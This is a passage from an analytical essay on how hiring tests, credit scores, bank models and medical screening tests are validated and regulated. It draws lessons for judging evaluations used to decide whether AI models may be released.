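- The study concentrated on jobs near the top of each line, while the company used the tests to fill entry-level jobs.
- The workers in the study were experienced and white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

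The mill's study found some real correlations, but with a vague criterion, in the wrong jobs and among the wrong people. An AI developer could make similar mistakes by validating an evaluation on its older models with expert users, then applying the result to a new model that novices will use.

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out what a proper validation study should contain. The Guidelines require validation only when a selection procedure has an adverse impact, which as a rule of thumb means that one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer whose test has no adverse impact can use it without showing that it works.

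A criterion-related study compares test scores with job outcomes. An employer that needs one first analyses the job to find the behaviour or results that matter, then chooses a criterion that represents them. It keeps the test scores from influencing the people who rate performance. If the criterion is success in training, the employer has to show that the training is relevant to the job. The people studied should resemble those who will take the test. The correlation between scores and performance should normally be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would appear no more than one time in twenty if the two were unrelated.

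The Guidelines don't set a minimum correlation. Statistical significance is a weak substitute, because it depends heavily on the size of the study. With 2,000 employees, a nearly useless correlation of 0.05 is significant. If a test's true correlation is 0.30, a study of 70 employees will miss significance more than a quarter of the time, and a study of 20 will miss it about three-quarters of the time. Anyone who required a significant result from a study of 20 frontier models would face the same serious problem. The Guidelines partly compensate by calling for close review when a test has a low correlation, a large study behind it and a large adverse impact. They therefore require stronger evidence when a test does more harm.

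They may also require stronger evidence for ranking applicants by score than for setting a pass mark on the same test, if ranking excludes more members of a protected group.

An employer can rely on another organisation's validity study only if job analyses show that workers in both places perform substantially the same major tasks. A test's reputation, its publisher's advertising and testimonials from other users don't count as evidence. But an employer that already has substantial evidence may keep using a test while completing the missing study. That exception could suit AI regulators, who will often have to act before the best study is finished.

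### The Guidelines in 2026

Congress wrote the three steps of a disparate-impact case into the statute in 1991. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

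In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It would presume that aptitude tests are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. It also objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 items that the Guidelines label "essential" for documenting a criterion-related study.

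The constitutional argument concerns race and has no obvious bearing on rules for AI models. The complaint about cost is relevant, because a long checklist can use up a small company's money without improving its test. But many of the items, such as how the researchers measured the criterion and whether they adjusted the correlation, are needed to judge a study. Presuming validity saves the employer this work and moves the risk of a bad test onto the applicants.

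The opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes. But federal enforcement has largely stopped. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to end investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The federal personnel agency, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

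The EEOC also plans to rescind its version of the Guidelines. Its timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has since sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue. Employers would still have to prove that their tests are job-related, but they would have no official explanation of how to do so. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether courts will keep applying the Guidelines' principles.

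In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach for automated hiring. She wants employers to answer the same question about any screening device, including software that scores résumés: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

### How well do hiring tests predict?

Even good hiring tests predict job performance only moderately. For two decades the standard figures came from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarised 85 years of research and put the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated many of the estimates and got lower ones.

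| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, replaced cognitive tests and work samples at the top of the ranking. Sackett called the paper a "course correction" for the field in an interview with SIOP, its professional society, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*.

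Much of the difference comes from a statistical adjustment. An employer sees how people perform only if it hires them, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. If the call centre hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will all be close together. The correlation among them will then be weaker than it would have been among all applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. When an employer has selected people directly on the test, the usual correction is

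$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

where *r* is the correlation among employees and *u* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25 between test scores and supervisors' ratings. Researchers first correct for the unreliability of the ratings, using the attenuation formula from the first section. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the estimate rises to 0.32. If applicants' scores are also 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, the range-restriction formula raises it to 0.46. This second correction accounts for more than half of the total increase, and it rests on an assumption about people whose job performance nobody observed.

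Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers often made this assumption without good grounds. Most validation studies are concurrent, meaning the employer tests existing employees whom it hired by some other method. Earlier researchers took their correction from the minority of studies in which employers had used the test to choose whom to hire, and applied it to every study.

The error can be large. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and the call centre hires the top fifth of applicants by score. The standard deviation of scores will then be 53% smaller among those hired than among all applicants. If the call centre instead hires the top fifth by interview rating, and those ratings correlate at 0.3 with test scores, the standard deviation of test scores will be less than 4% smaller, so almost no correction is needed.

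Critics such as In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth reply that range restriction can still matter in concurrent studies. Employees may have passed through several rounds of selection, and the weakest may have left. Making no correction assumes that these processes had no effect, which is also a guess. Both sides have a point, but a researcher who raises an estimate should have data on how much the range shrank. Without that data, the uncorrected figure is a more defensible basis for a rule, as long as everyone understands that it may be too low.

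A test's validity can also vary widely around its average. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), the same team stresses this variation for structured interviews, with the middle 80% of correlations running from about 0.18 to 0.66 across settings. An employer that assumes the average of 0.42 applies to its own interviews could be badly wrong. Estimates can also become outdated. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024), Sackett and another group of colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 for cognitive tests in studies from this century.

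### When a correlation of 0.30 is enough

A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.30 with job performance is often useful, even though the scores account for only 9% of the variation in performance. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell showed why in 1939, when they published tables that give the share of new employees who will succeed, based on the test's validity, the share of applicants who are suitable, and the share of applicants the employer hires.

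Suppose 500 people apply for 100 dispatcher posts at a call centre, and half of the applicants are suitable. Hiring at random would give the centre about 50 suitable dispatchers, and hiring the 100 top scorers on a test with a validity of 0.30 would give it about 67.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Rejected | 183 | 217 | 400 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 500 |

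Using the test gets the call centre 17 more good dispatchers in every 100 hires. At a validity of 0.50, close to Schmidt and Hunter's figure for cognitive tests, the gain would be 28, so the dispute over range restriction affects the estimate by about 11 good hires per 100.

The average gain in performance is proportional to the correlation, not its square. Hiring on this test therefore yields 30% of the improvement that a perfect test would, even though the test accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance. An employer that makes hundreds of such decisions will reliably get this gain, since it cares about the average and can dismiss people who perform badly.

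The test is much less informative about any one applicant. Of the 400 people rejected, 183 (46%) would have succeeded, compared with 50% of all applicants. As evidence that someone is unsuitable, rejection has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, compared with 9 for a flag in the earlier example of 200 AI models. The call centre can tolerate this because it has only 100 posts and must turn away 400 people whatever method it uses, and most of those people can apply elsewhere.

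The test also helps less when the employer hires most applicants. If the call centre had to hire 90% of them, the same test would raise the success rate only from 50% to about 52%. A regulator that expects to allow most models is closer to this position. But unlike the call centre, it has no fixed number of places to fill, so it doesn't have to block any models, and every harmless model it blocks is an avoidable loss.

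Courts have been stricter about test scores when a decision can't be undone. Florida used to treat an IQ score above 70 as conclusive proof that a prisoner was not intellectually disabled and could therefore be executed. Although IQ tests are far more reliable than most measures in psychology, the Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because it ignored the test's margin of error. A prisoner whose score fell within that margin of 70 had to be allowed to present other evidence, such as a history of being unable to manage everyday life.

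Low base rates make individual decisions harder still. Suppose an AI evaluation correlates at 0.30 with how dangerous a model is, both quantities follow bell curves, and a regulator wants to stop the most dangerous 5% of models. A model that scores two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of the others, has roughly a 14% chance of being in that 5%. That is nearly three times the base rate and a good reason to examine the model more closely. But if the regulator banned every model with that score, about six of every seven bans would be mistaken.

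## How do lenders prove that a credit score works?

A credit score is a number that summarises a person's borrowing record, including missed payments and outstanding balances, to predict whether they will repay a new loan. Lenders can check that prediction against their own accounts, which show who repaid. Repayment is a better criterion than supervisors' opinions of their staff, which employers usually have to rely on to validate a hiring test.

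### What a lender gains from validation

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans American lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, makes an exception for age. A lender may include it in a scoring system if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, lists four conditions:

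- The system's data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose is to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
- Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

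A new lender can use another company's scoring system, but must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails validation, it loses its legal status for that lender. The regulation sets no timetable for revalidation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests checking the share of late payers in each score band, or whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original study.

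Meeting the standard gives a lender the narrow benefit of being allowed to score age directly. A system that falls short is still legal, as BankersOnline points out, but it counts as "judgmental", so the lender can't score age directly. It may still ask, for example, whether an applicant's income will last into retirement. Even a validated system must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*.

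Lenders keep this permission only while they have evidence to support it. An AI law could copy this arrangement by letting a developer use an evaluation to clear its models only while the evaluation keeps passing its own validity checks. The weakness is that Regulation B, like the hiring Guidelines, sets no minimum accuracy.

Regulation B also used to apply the reasoning of *Griggs* and *Albemarle* to credit decisions. The CFPB removed this "effects test" effective July 2026, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the change. The four conditions for using age are still in force.

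### One validation, step by step

Suppose a lender builds a score from 20,000 loans it made in 2021. It counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls at least 90 days behind within 24 months. A fixed window matters because older loans have had more time to default. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* calls a consistent outcome measure essential.

The formula will look more accurate on these 20,000 loans than it is, because some of the patterns it uses are accidents of this group. The lender therefore tests it on a later sample of 10,000 loans from 2023, whose outcomes are known by the end of 2025. The lender sorts these loans by score into five equal bands and compares predicted and actual defaults in each band.

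| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2,000 | 208 | 260 | 13% |
| Second | 2,000 | 96 | 120 | 6% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 52 | 65 | 3.25% |
| Fourth | 2,000 | 28 | 35 | 1.75% |
| Highest | 2,000 | 16 | 20 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 500 | 5% |

The lender first checks ranking power, which is how well the score places likely defaulters below likely repayers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic measures this as the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall below that score. The two lowest bands contain 380 of the 500 defaulters (76%) and 3,620 of the 9,500 repayers (38%), so the KS statistic is about 0.38. In medical testing terms, the KS statistic is the maximum of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 across all thresholds.

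The Gini coefficient uses the whole range of scores:

$$\text{Gini} = 2 \times \text{area under the ROC curve} - 1$$

Here the area is about 0.74, so a randomly chosen defaulter has about a 74% chance of scoring below a randomly chosen repayer. The Gini coefficient is therefore about 0.48, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. If the coefficient had been 0.52 on the 2021 loans, a drop to 0.48 would be normal, but a drop to 0.30 would suggest that the formula mostly fit patterns peculiar to the 2021 loans.

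These figures are modest compared with the imaginary AI evaluation in the first section, which had an area of about 0.965. If this lender refused everyone in the lowest band, 87% of the people it turned away would have repaid. Refusing them may still be right, because one default can wipe out the profit on many good loans, and the applicants can try another lender. Credit scores misclassify many applicants, but lenders know roughly how many and can plan for the errors.

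Lenders next check calibration, which is whether the predicted default rates match the actual ones. This score fails because defaults in every band were 25% higher than predicted. The Gini and KS statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't detect this error. Doubling every predicted probability wouldn't change either statistic.

The error can be expensive. Suppose the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $8,500 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of about 5.6%. At the 4.8% rate it predicted for the second band, it expected to make $136,000. At the actual rate of 6%, it lost $80,000. The lender can correct this by raising its predicted rates without changing how it ranks borrowers. An AI regulator would face the same problem if its rule banned any model whose estimated probability of causing harm exceeded a fixed limit.

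A lender can carry out this exercise more easily than people in most fields could, because it has thousands of cases, its accounts record each default, and it knows the outcomes within two years. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults among 10,000 loans would rarely differ from the predicted 400 by more than about 40 through chance alone. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the extra 100 defaults, but a weaker economy or a faulty score could.

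With 100 loans and 5 defaults, the same area of 0.74 would have a margin of error of about 0.26 either way, so the lender couldn't rule out that the score was no better than guessing. Someone validating an AI evaluation will usually have only tens of models.

After the lender starts using the score, it has to watch for drift, a change in the applicants or in how well the score predicts. One common measure is the population stability index:

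$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here *e* is a band's share of applicants in the original study and *a* is its share now. Suppose each of five bands originally held 20% of applicants, and the shares from lowest to highest band are now 35%, 25%, 18%, 13% and 9%. The index is then about 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and a value above 0.25 is a major change. This lender's index falls between the two, so it should investigate.

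The index gives an early warning because it doesn't require outcomes. But it won't show it if people with the same scores begin to default more often.

### The applicants who never got a loan

Regulation B requires data on applicants, but lenders see repayment only from the applicants they accept. Reject inference methods try to estimate whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose the lender also refused 4,000 applicants whose scores fell in the lowest band. The simplest method is to assume that they would have defaulted at the same 13% rate as accepted borrowers in that band, which gives 520 defaults. But loan officers may have refused them for reasons the score doesn't capture, such as an unstable job. If 20% of them would have defaulted, the total would be 800. Some lenders assume a higher default rate for refused applicants, but without further data they can only guess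 how much higher it should be.

One source of data on refused applicants is how they repaid other loans. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used debts such as car loans to estimate the default risk of people who had been refused mortgages. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on mortgages, which supports the method. The study also found that a widely used score predicted later defaults 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants, a weakness that may not show in an overall Gini coefficient.

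The most direct method is to lend to a random sample of refused applicants. On the invented figures above, lending to 200 of them would cost about $260,000 if 20% defaulted, and the bank could estimate their default rate to within about 6 percentage points. A bank can treat that cost as a research expense. A regulator that blocks AI models also lacks data on how the blocked models would have behaved, but it could hardly release a random sample of models it believes to be dangerous.

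### How mortgage models failed before 2008

Mortgage lenders had millions of records in the early 2000s, yet many of their models badly underestimated defaults. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. They fitted a model to loans from a period when lenders sold relatively few mortgages to investors. The model systematically underpredicted defaults in the later period, when lenders sold many more.

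They argue that investors judged loans mainly by a few recorded figures, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Lenders that planned to sell a loan had less reason to check anything else, such as whether the borrower's income was secure. A borrower with a given score was therefore a worse risk than before. The market's use of the scores had weakened their relation to default, and a stability index based on scores alone would not have shown this.

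Rising house prices also hid worsening loan quality for a time, because borrowers in trouble could often sell or refinance instead of defaulting. Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert, in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2011), found that loan quality had worsened for six years in a row before the crisis. Feedback within two years is useful, but it tests a score only under the conditions of those two years.

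The government made a related mistake when it gave a model's output direct legal force but didn't keep the model valid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, and a federal stress test determined how much capital they needed to survive a severe downturn. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the test's default model while the rule was in force, and that the test's scenario for house prices was too mild. In the spring of 2008 both companies still held more capital than the test required, but the government took control of them that September.

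### What supervisors ask of banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It told banks to validate their models, compare predictions with outcomes and review each model at least once a year. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of a model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed.

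The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April. It keeps effective challenge and the comparison of model outputs with actual outcomes, but lets the frequency of validation vary with the model. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before finishing validation if the bank applies suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

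The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of such systems, and it withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

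European rules are stricter because they let a bank's own models determine how much capital it must hold. Under the Basel standards, which national regulators set together, a bank can use its own default estimates if its supervisor approves. A lower estimate usually reduces the capital required, so banks benefit from optimistic models, much as an AI developer benefits from an evaluation that finds no danger.

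The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation counters this incentive. A bank generally needs at least five years of default data and three years' experience with broadly similar rating systems. Staff independent of the developers must validate each model. At least once a year, the bank must also compare predicted with actual default rates for each grade of borrower. If defaults keep exceeding the predictions, the bank must raise its estimates.

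Banks must also add a margin of conservatism for weaknesses in their data, changes in lending practice and ordinary statistical error. Suppose 40 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, a rate of 4%. To keep the chance of an underestimate to roughly one in ten, a bank could add 1.28 standard errors and use 4.8%. With the same rate among 100,000 borrowers, it would need only 4.1%. The smaller margin gives the bank a reason to collect more data. The calculation works less well for loans that almost never default. The EU's Code of Practice for AI lacks this kind of calculation.

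Banks still had an incentive to be optimistic under these rules. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank inspected internal models at 65 large banks. Its findings added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total used to calculate how much capital they need. Under the final Basel standards, a bank's own models can't reduce this total below 72.5% of the figure that standard formulas give. This limit, which the EU is phasing in, applies even to well-validated models.

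### Approving a mortgage score

The federal process for mortgage credit scores sets a minimum accuracy. Under a rule from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, any score that the two companies require must be accurate at two or more points in the economic cycle (eCFR, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models*, 2019). The rule's term for this is "reliability", which here means that predictions hold up when conditions change, not that repeated tests agree.

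Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) set the minimum KS statistic at 0.35. The companies tested the scores on mortgages they had bought in 2009–10 and 2016–17, using the same definition of default as the imaginary lender above. Credit agencies keep old records, so they could work out what a new score would have been years earlier and compare it with what the borrower did next. AI regulators could use the same method by running new evaluations on old models, if developers kept those models available.

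The companies based the 0.35 minimum on how well the existing score, Classic FICO, had performed. Meeting it therefore shows that a new score is about as good as the old one, not that either is good enough given the costs of its mistakes. Scores submitted later must be more accurate than the one already in use.

The process is so slow that a frontier AI model would be obsolete long before it ended. The effort began in 2014, and FHFA announced the approval of two new scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in October 2022 (FHFA, 2022). Lenders in general could use VantageScore 4.0 from September 2026 (FHFA, *Credit Scores*, 2026). The target for the full rollout of FICO 10T is September 2028 (Once, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, 2026).

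The two companies that make the scores disagree about which is better, even with data on tens of millions of loans. *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), which FICO commissioned, found FICO 10T ahead on every measure. VantageScore said the study was full of "statistical swindles", according to *FICO, VantageScore Continue Battle* (Hollier, 2026).

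FICO and VantageScore disagree partly about borrowers missing from the mortgage data. FICO argues that the data largely exclude people with scores below 620, and that this understates Classic FICO's predictive power by 15% or more. This is the same range restriction that complicates hiring studies. VantageScore objects that the data also leave out about 5 million creditworthy people whom FICO 10T doesn't score. The mortgage records can't settle either point because they contain only approved loans.

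Two validated scores can also differ widely for the same person. A mortgage executive quoted by Once describes borrowers who score 642 with FICO and 708 with VantageScore, a difference that can save them thousands of dollars. Lenders can now choose which score to submit for each loan, so they have an incentive to submit whichever gets the better price. The higher of two imperfect scores is more likely to be too high, so loans submitted with a score of 708 will tend to default more often than the validation study predicted. The actuarial firm Milliman found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to raise their fees to make up for this. Developers would have a similar incentive if an AI law let them choose among several approved evaluations.

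## When is a medical screening test good enough to offer to healthy people?

A health service that wants to offer a test to healthy people needs evidence that acting on the results makes those people better off, as well as evidence that the test is accurate. An accurate test may find a cancer that no treatment can cure, or one that would never have made the patient ill. Lenders have less of this problem, because a lender that can predict defaults can usually profit by refusing the loan or charging more for it.

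### The criteria

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by J. M. G. Wilson, a British medical official, and G. Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Their ten criteria, which the training site HealthKnowledge reprints, are in short:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
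4. The disease has a recognisable early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The public finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost is reasonable compared with medical spending as a whole.
10. The search for cases continues over time.

Only the fifth and sixth are about the test. The rest concern the disease, the treatment and the health service.

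The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* expands the list to 20. The test must be validated, with a known spread of results in the target population and an agreed cut-off. There should be high-quality randomised trials showing that the whole programme reduces deaths or illness. Researchers in these trials choose at random who is offered screening, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the offer. The benefits must outweigh harms such as false positives and complications. Enough staff must be in place before the programme starts.

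The UK National Screening Committee sets a high standard because most people who take a screening test will never develop the disease. *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) states, "A promising test or technology on its own is not sufficient." The committee makes some allowance for high-risk groups in which a trial may be impractical or unethical, but it still expects a trial where one is feasible.

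The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts, looks for the same kind of evidence. If no trial has compared screening with no screening, it examines each step from the test to early diagnosis, treatment and better health. It grades each service by its net benefit (benefits minus harms) and by how certain the evidence is. It recommends offering services graded A or B, offering those graded C selectively, and not offering those graded D. It can also declare the evidence insufficient. The law requires most private insurers to pay in full for services graded A or B.

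To meet this standard, an AI trigger would need evidence that holding back flagged models reduces harm. Even if a test identified dangerous models perfectly, delaying their release could achieve nothing, for example if a competitor released an equally capable model the following week.

### Prostate screening after 23 years

Prostate-specific antigen, or PSA, is a protein that leaks from the prostate into the blood. Cancer raises the level, but so do infection and ordinary enlargement with age. A man with a high reading usually has further tests, which may include a scan and a biopsy, in which doctors check tissue samples for cancer.

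The longest large trial of PSA screening began in 1993 and covers eight European countries. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reported its results after a median follow-up of 23 years. Prostate cancer killed 1.4% of the men invited for screening and 1.6% of those not invited, according to ReachMD's *Implications of Prolonged PSA Screening on Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (2025).

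Britain's CAP trial tested a weaker programme, a single invitation to one PSA test. Martin, Turner and colleagues published its 15-year results in 2024.

| | European trial | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 162,236, aged 55–69 | About 415,000, aged 50–69 |
| Offer | Repeated PSA tests | One PSA test |
| Median follow-up | 23 years | 15 years |
| Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | 13% | 8% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.22 percentage points | 0.09 percentage points |
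| Men invited per death averted | 456 | About 1,100 |

Only 36% of the men invited in CAP took the test. If they received all the benefit, screening averted about one death for every 400 men tested. The number of men invited per death averted therefore depends on how many accept the test as well as on how well screening works.

Both trials found that screening saves lives. The main argument against it is overdiagnosis, the detection of a disease that would never have harmed the person. An overdiagnosed man really has cancer, so he isn't a false positive. But many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man would have died of something else without knowing he had cancer. Surgery or radiotherapy can't lengthen his life and can leave him incontinent or impotent.

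Nobody can tell which men are overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate the number by comparing diagnoses between the two groups in a trial. In the European trial, the rate of prostate cancer diagnosis was 30% higher among men invited to screening. For each death averted, about 12 more men learned they had cancer. After 23 years, most of those extra diagnoses are probably overdiagnoses, although a few of the cancers might still have caused symptoms later.

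The balance looked worse 16 years into the trial, when Roobol and her colleagues counted 628 men invited and 18 diagnosed for each death averted. The harms of screening appear within months, but the deaths it prevents would have happened many years later, so a short trial tends to underestimate the benefit. Doctors can reduce the harm by monitoring low-risk cancers instead of treating them at once.

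Accuracy figures alone can't settle whether saving one life justifies 12 diagnoses, and official bodies have been cautious. In 2018 the US Task Force gave PSA screening a C grade for men aged 55 to 69 and a D for older men. In draft advice in November 2025, the UK committee recommended against screening all men because it would probably do more harm than good, and proposed screening only men with certain inherited BRCA gene variants.

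An AI evaluation can produce something like overdiagnosis when it finds a dangerous ability that nobody would have used to cause harm. A more accurate test of that ability wouldn't fix this, because the result is already correct.

### An accurate blood test that missed its main goal

Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and chemical tags on those fragments differ from the tags on DNA from healthy cells. Galleri, a test made by the American company Grail, looks for these differences. It can flag many kinds of cancer and predict where in the body the cancer started.

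The NHS-Galleri trial, which Grail funded, took blood from 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77. After taking the first sample, the researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They tested the blood of one group and stored the blood of the other. Participants gave up to three samples, a year apart. Only those who tested positive were told their result, and the NHS then investigated them as it would any patient with suspected cancer.

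In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) analysed 197,146 test results and used the national cancer registry to see who was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months.

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 937 | 864 | 1,801 |
| Negative | 2,114 | 193,231 | 195,345 |
| Total | 3,051 | 194,095 | 197,146 |

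The specificity was 99.55% and the positive predictive value was 52%. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 69, far better than the 9 of the imaginary AI evaluation in the first section. The test needed this accuracy because cancer was so rare among the participants. If the specificity had been 95%, which many people would consider excellent, the test would have produced about 9,700 false positives instead of 864, and the positive predictive value would have been 9%.

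A negative result is much less informative than a positive one. The test found only 31% of the cancers, and the risk of a diagnosis within the year fell from 1.5% before the test to 1.1% after a negative result. Neal and colleagues therefore warn against using a negative result to rule out any cancer.

The main question was whether testing would reduce the number of late-stage cancers. Doctors grade most cancers from stage I, when the cancer is small and local, to stage IV, when it has spread to distant parts of the body. The researchers chose 12 types that cause most cancer deaths, and their model had suggested testing would cut stage III and IV diagnoses by about 20%. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found no reduction. The rate of late-stage diagnoses was 3% higher in the tested group, with a 95% confidence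 interval from 8% lower to 14% higher.

The numbers of people by stage show what happened:

| Stage at diagnosis, 12 cancer types | Tested group | Untested group |
|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers but more stage III cancers, and the increase in stage III was larger than the decrease in stage IV. Some patients may have learned of their cancer at stage III instead of stage IV, which could help them. Others may have had a stage III cancer that would otherwise have gone undetected until after the trial. The counts don't show how many patients there were of each kind.

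On the NHS-Galleri website, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, describes a reduction of more than 20% in stage IV cancers. That figure comes from the second and third rounds, while the reduction over the whole trial was 14% for the 12 cancer types. A permanent programme would consist mostly of later rounds, which is a reason to look at them, but leaving out the first round also leaves out much of the excess of stage III cancers. Under the trial's statistical plan, the stage IV reduction was a secondary result that couldn't be formally tested once the trial had missed its main goal. The reduction is a good reason to keep following the participants, but it is a weak basis for screening a whole country.

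The trial may still show a benefit, because follow-up was short and researchers plan to compare deaths later. Late-stage cancer was only a proxy for deaths, similar to the proxies that drug regulators sometimes accept.

Health authorities have differed over how long to wait. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* reports that NHS England was willing to start a separate pilot if first-year results looked extremely promising, but decided not to after seeing a confidential report. In September 2026 an American advisory panel voted 6 to 4 that Galleri was effective and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks, as Mogensen reports in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*. All ten members agreed that it was safe. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, and Grail already sells the test in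 the United States without the agency's approval.

### How studies make a test look better than it is

Early studies of a test often compare patients who clearly have a disease with people who are clearly well. Klein, Richards and colleagues did this for Galleri in 2021. They reported a sensitivity of 51.5%, compared with 31% in the NHS trial, while specificity was nearly the same in both.

Part of the fall probably reflects spectrum bias, which occurs when the cases in a study are easier to classify than those the test will be used on. In the 2021 study, Galleri detected about 17% of stage I cancers, 40% of stage II, 77% of stage III and 90% of stage IV. At those rates, overall sensitivity would be 56% if the cancers were spread equally across the stages, but 39% if half were at stage I, a quarter at stage II, 15% at stage III and 10% at stage IV. Unlike the 2021 results, the NHS trial's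 results also included cancers that may have begun after the blood sample was taken.

Healthy volunteers can inflate specificity in the same way. A stool test for blood will rarely flag a healthy young adult, but it may flag an older person with haemorrhoids. Validating an AI evaluation by comparing the newest frontier models with five-year-old chatbots would give similarly inflated results, and would show little about models close to the threshold.

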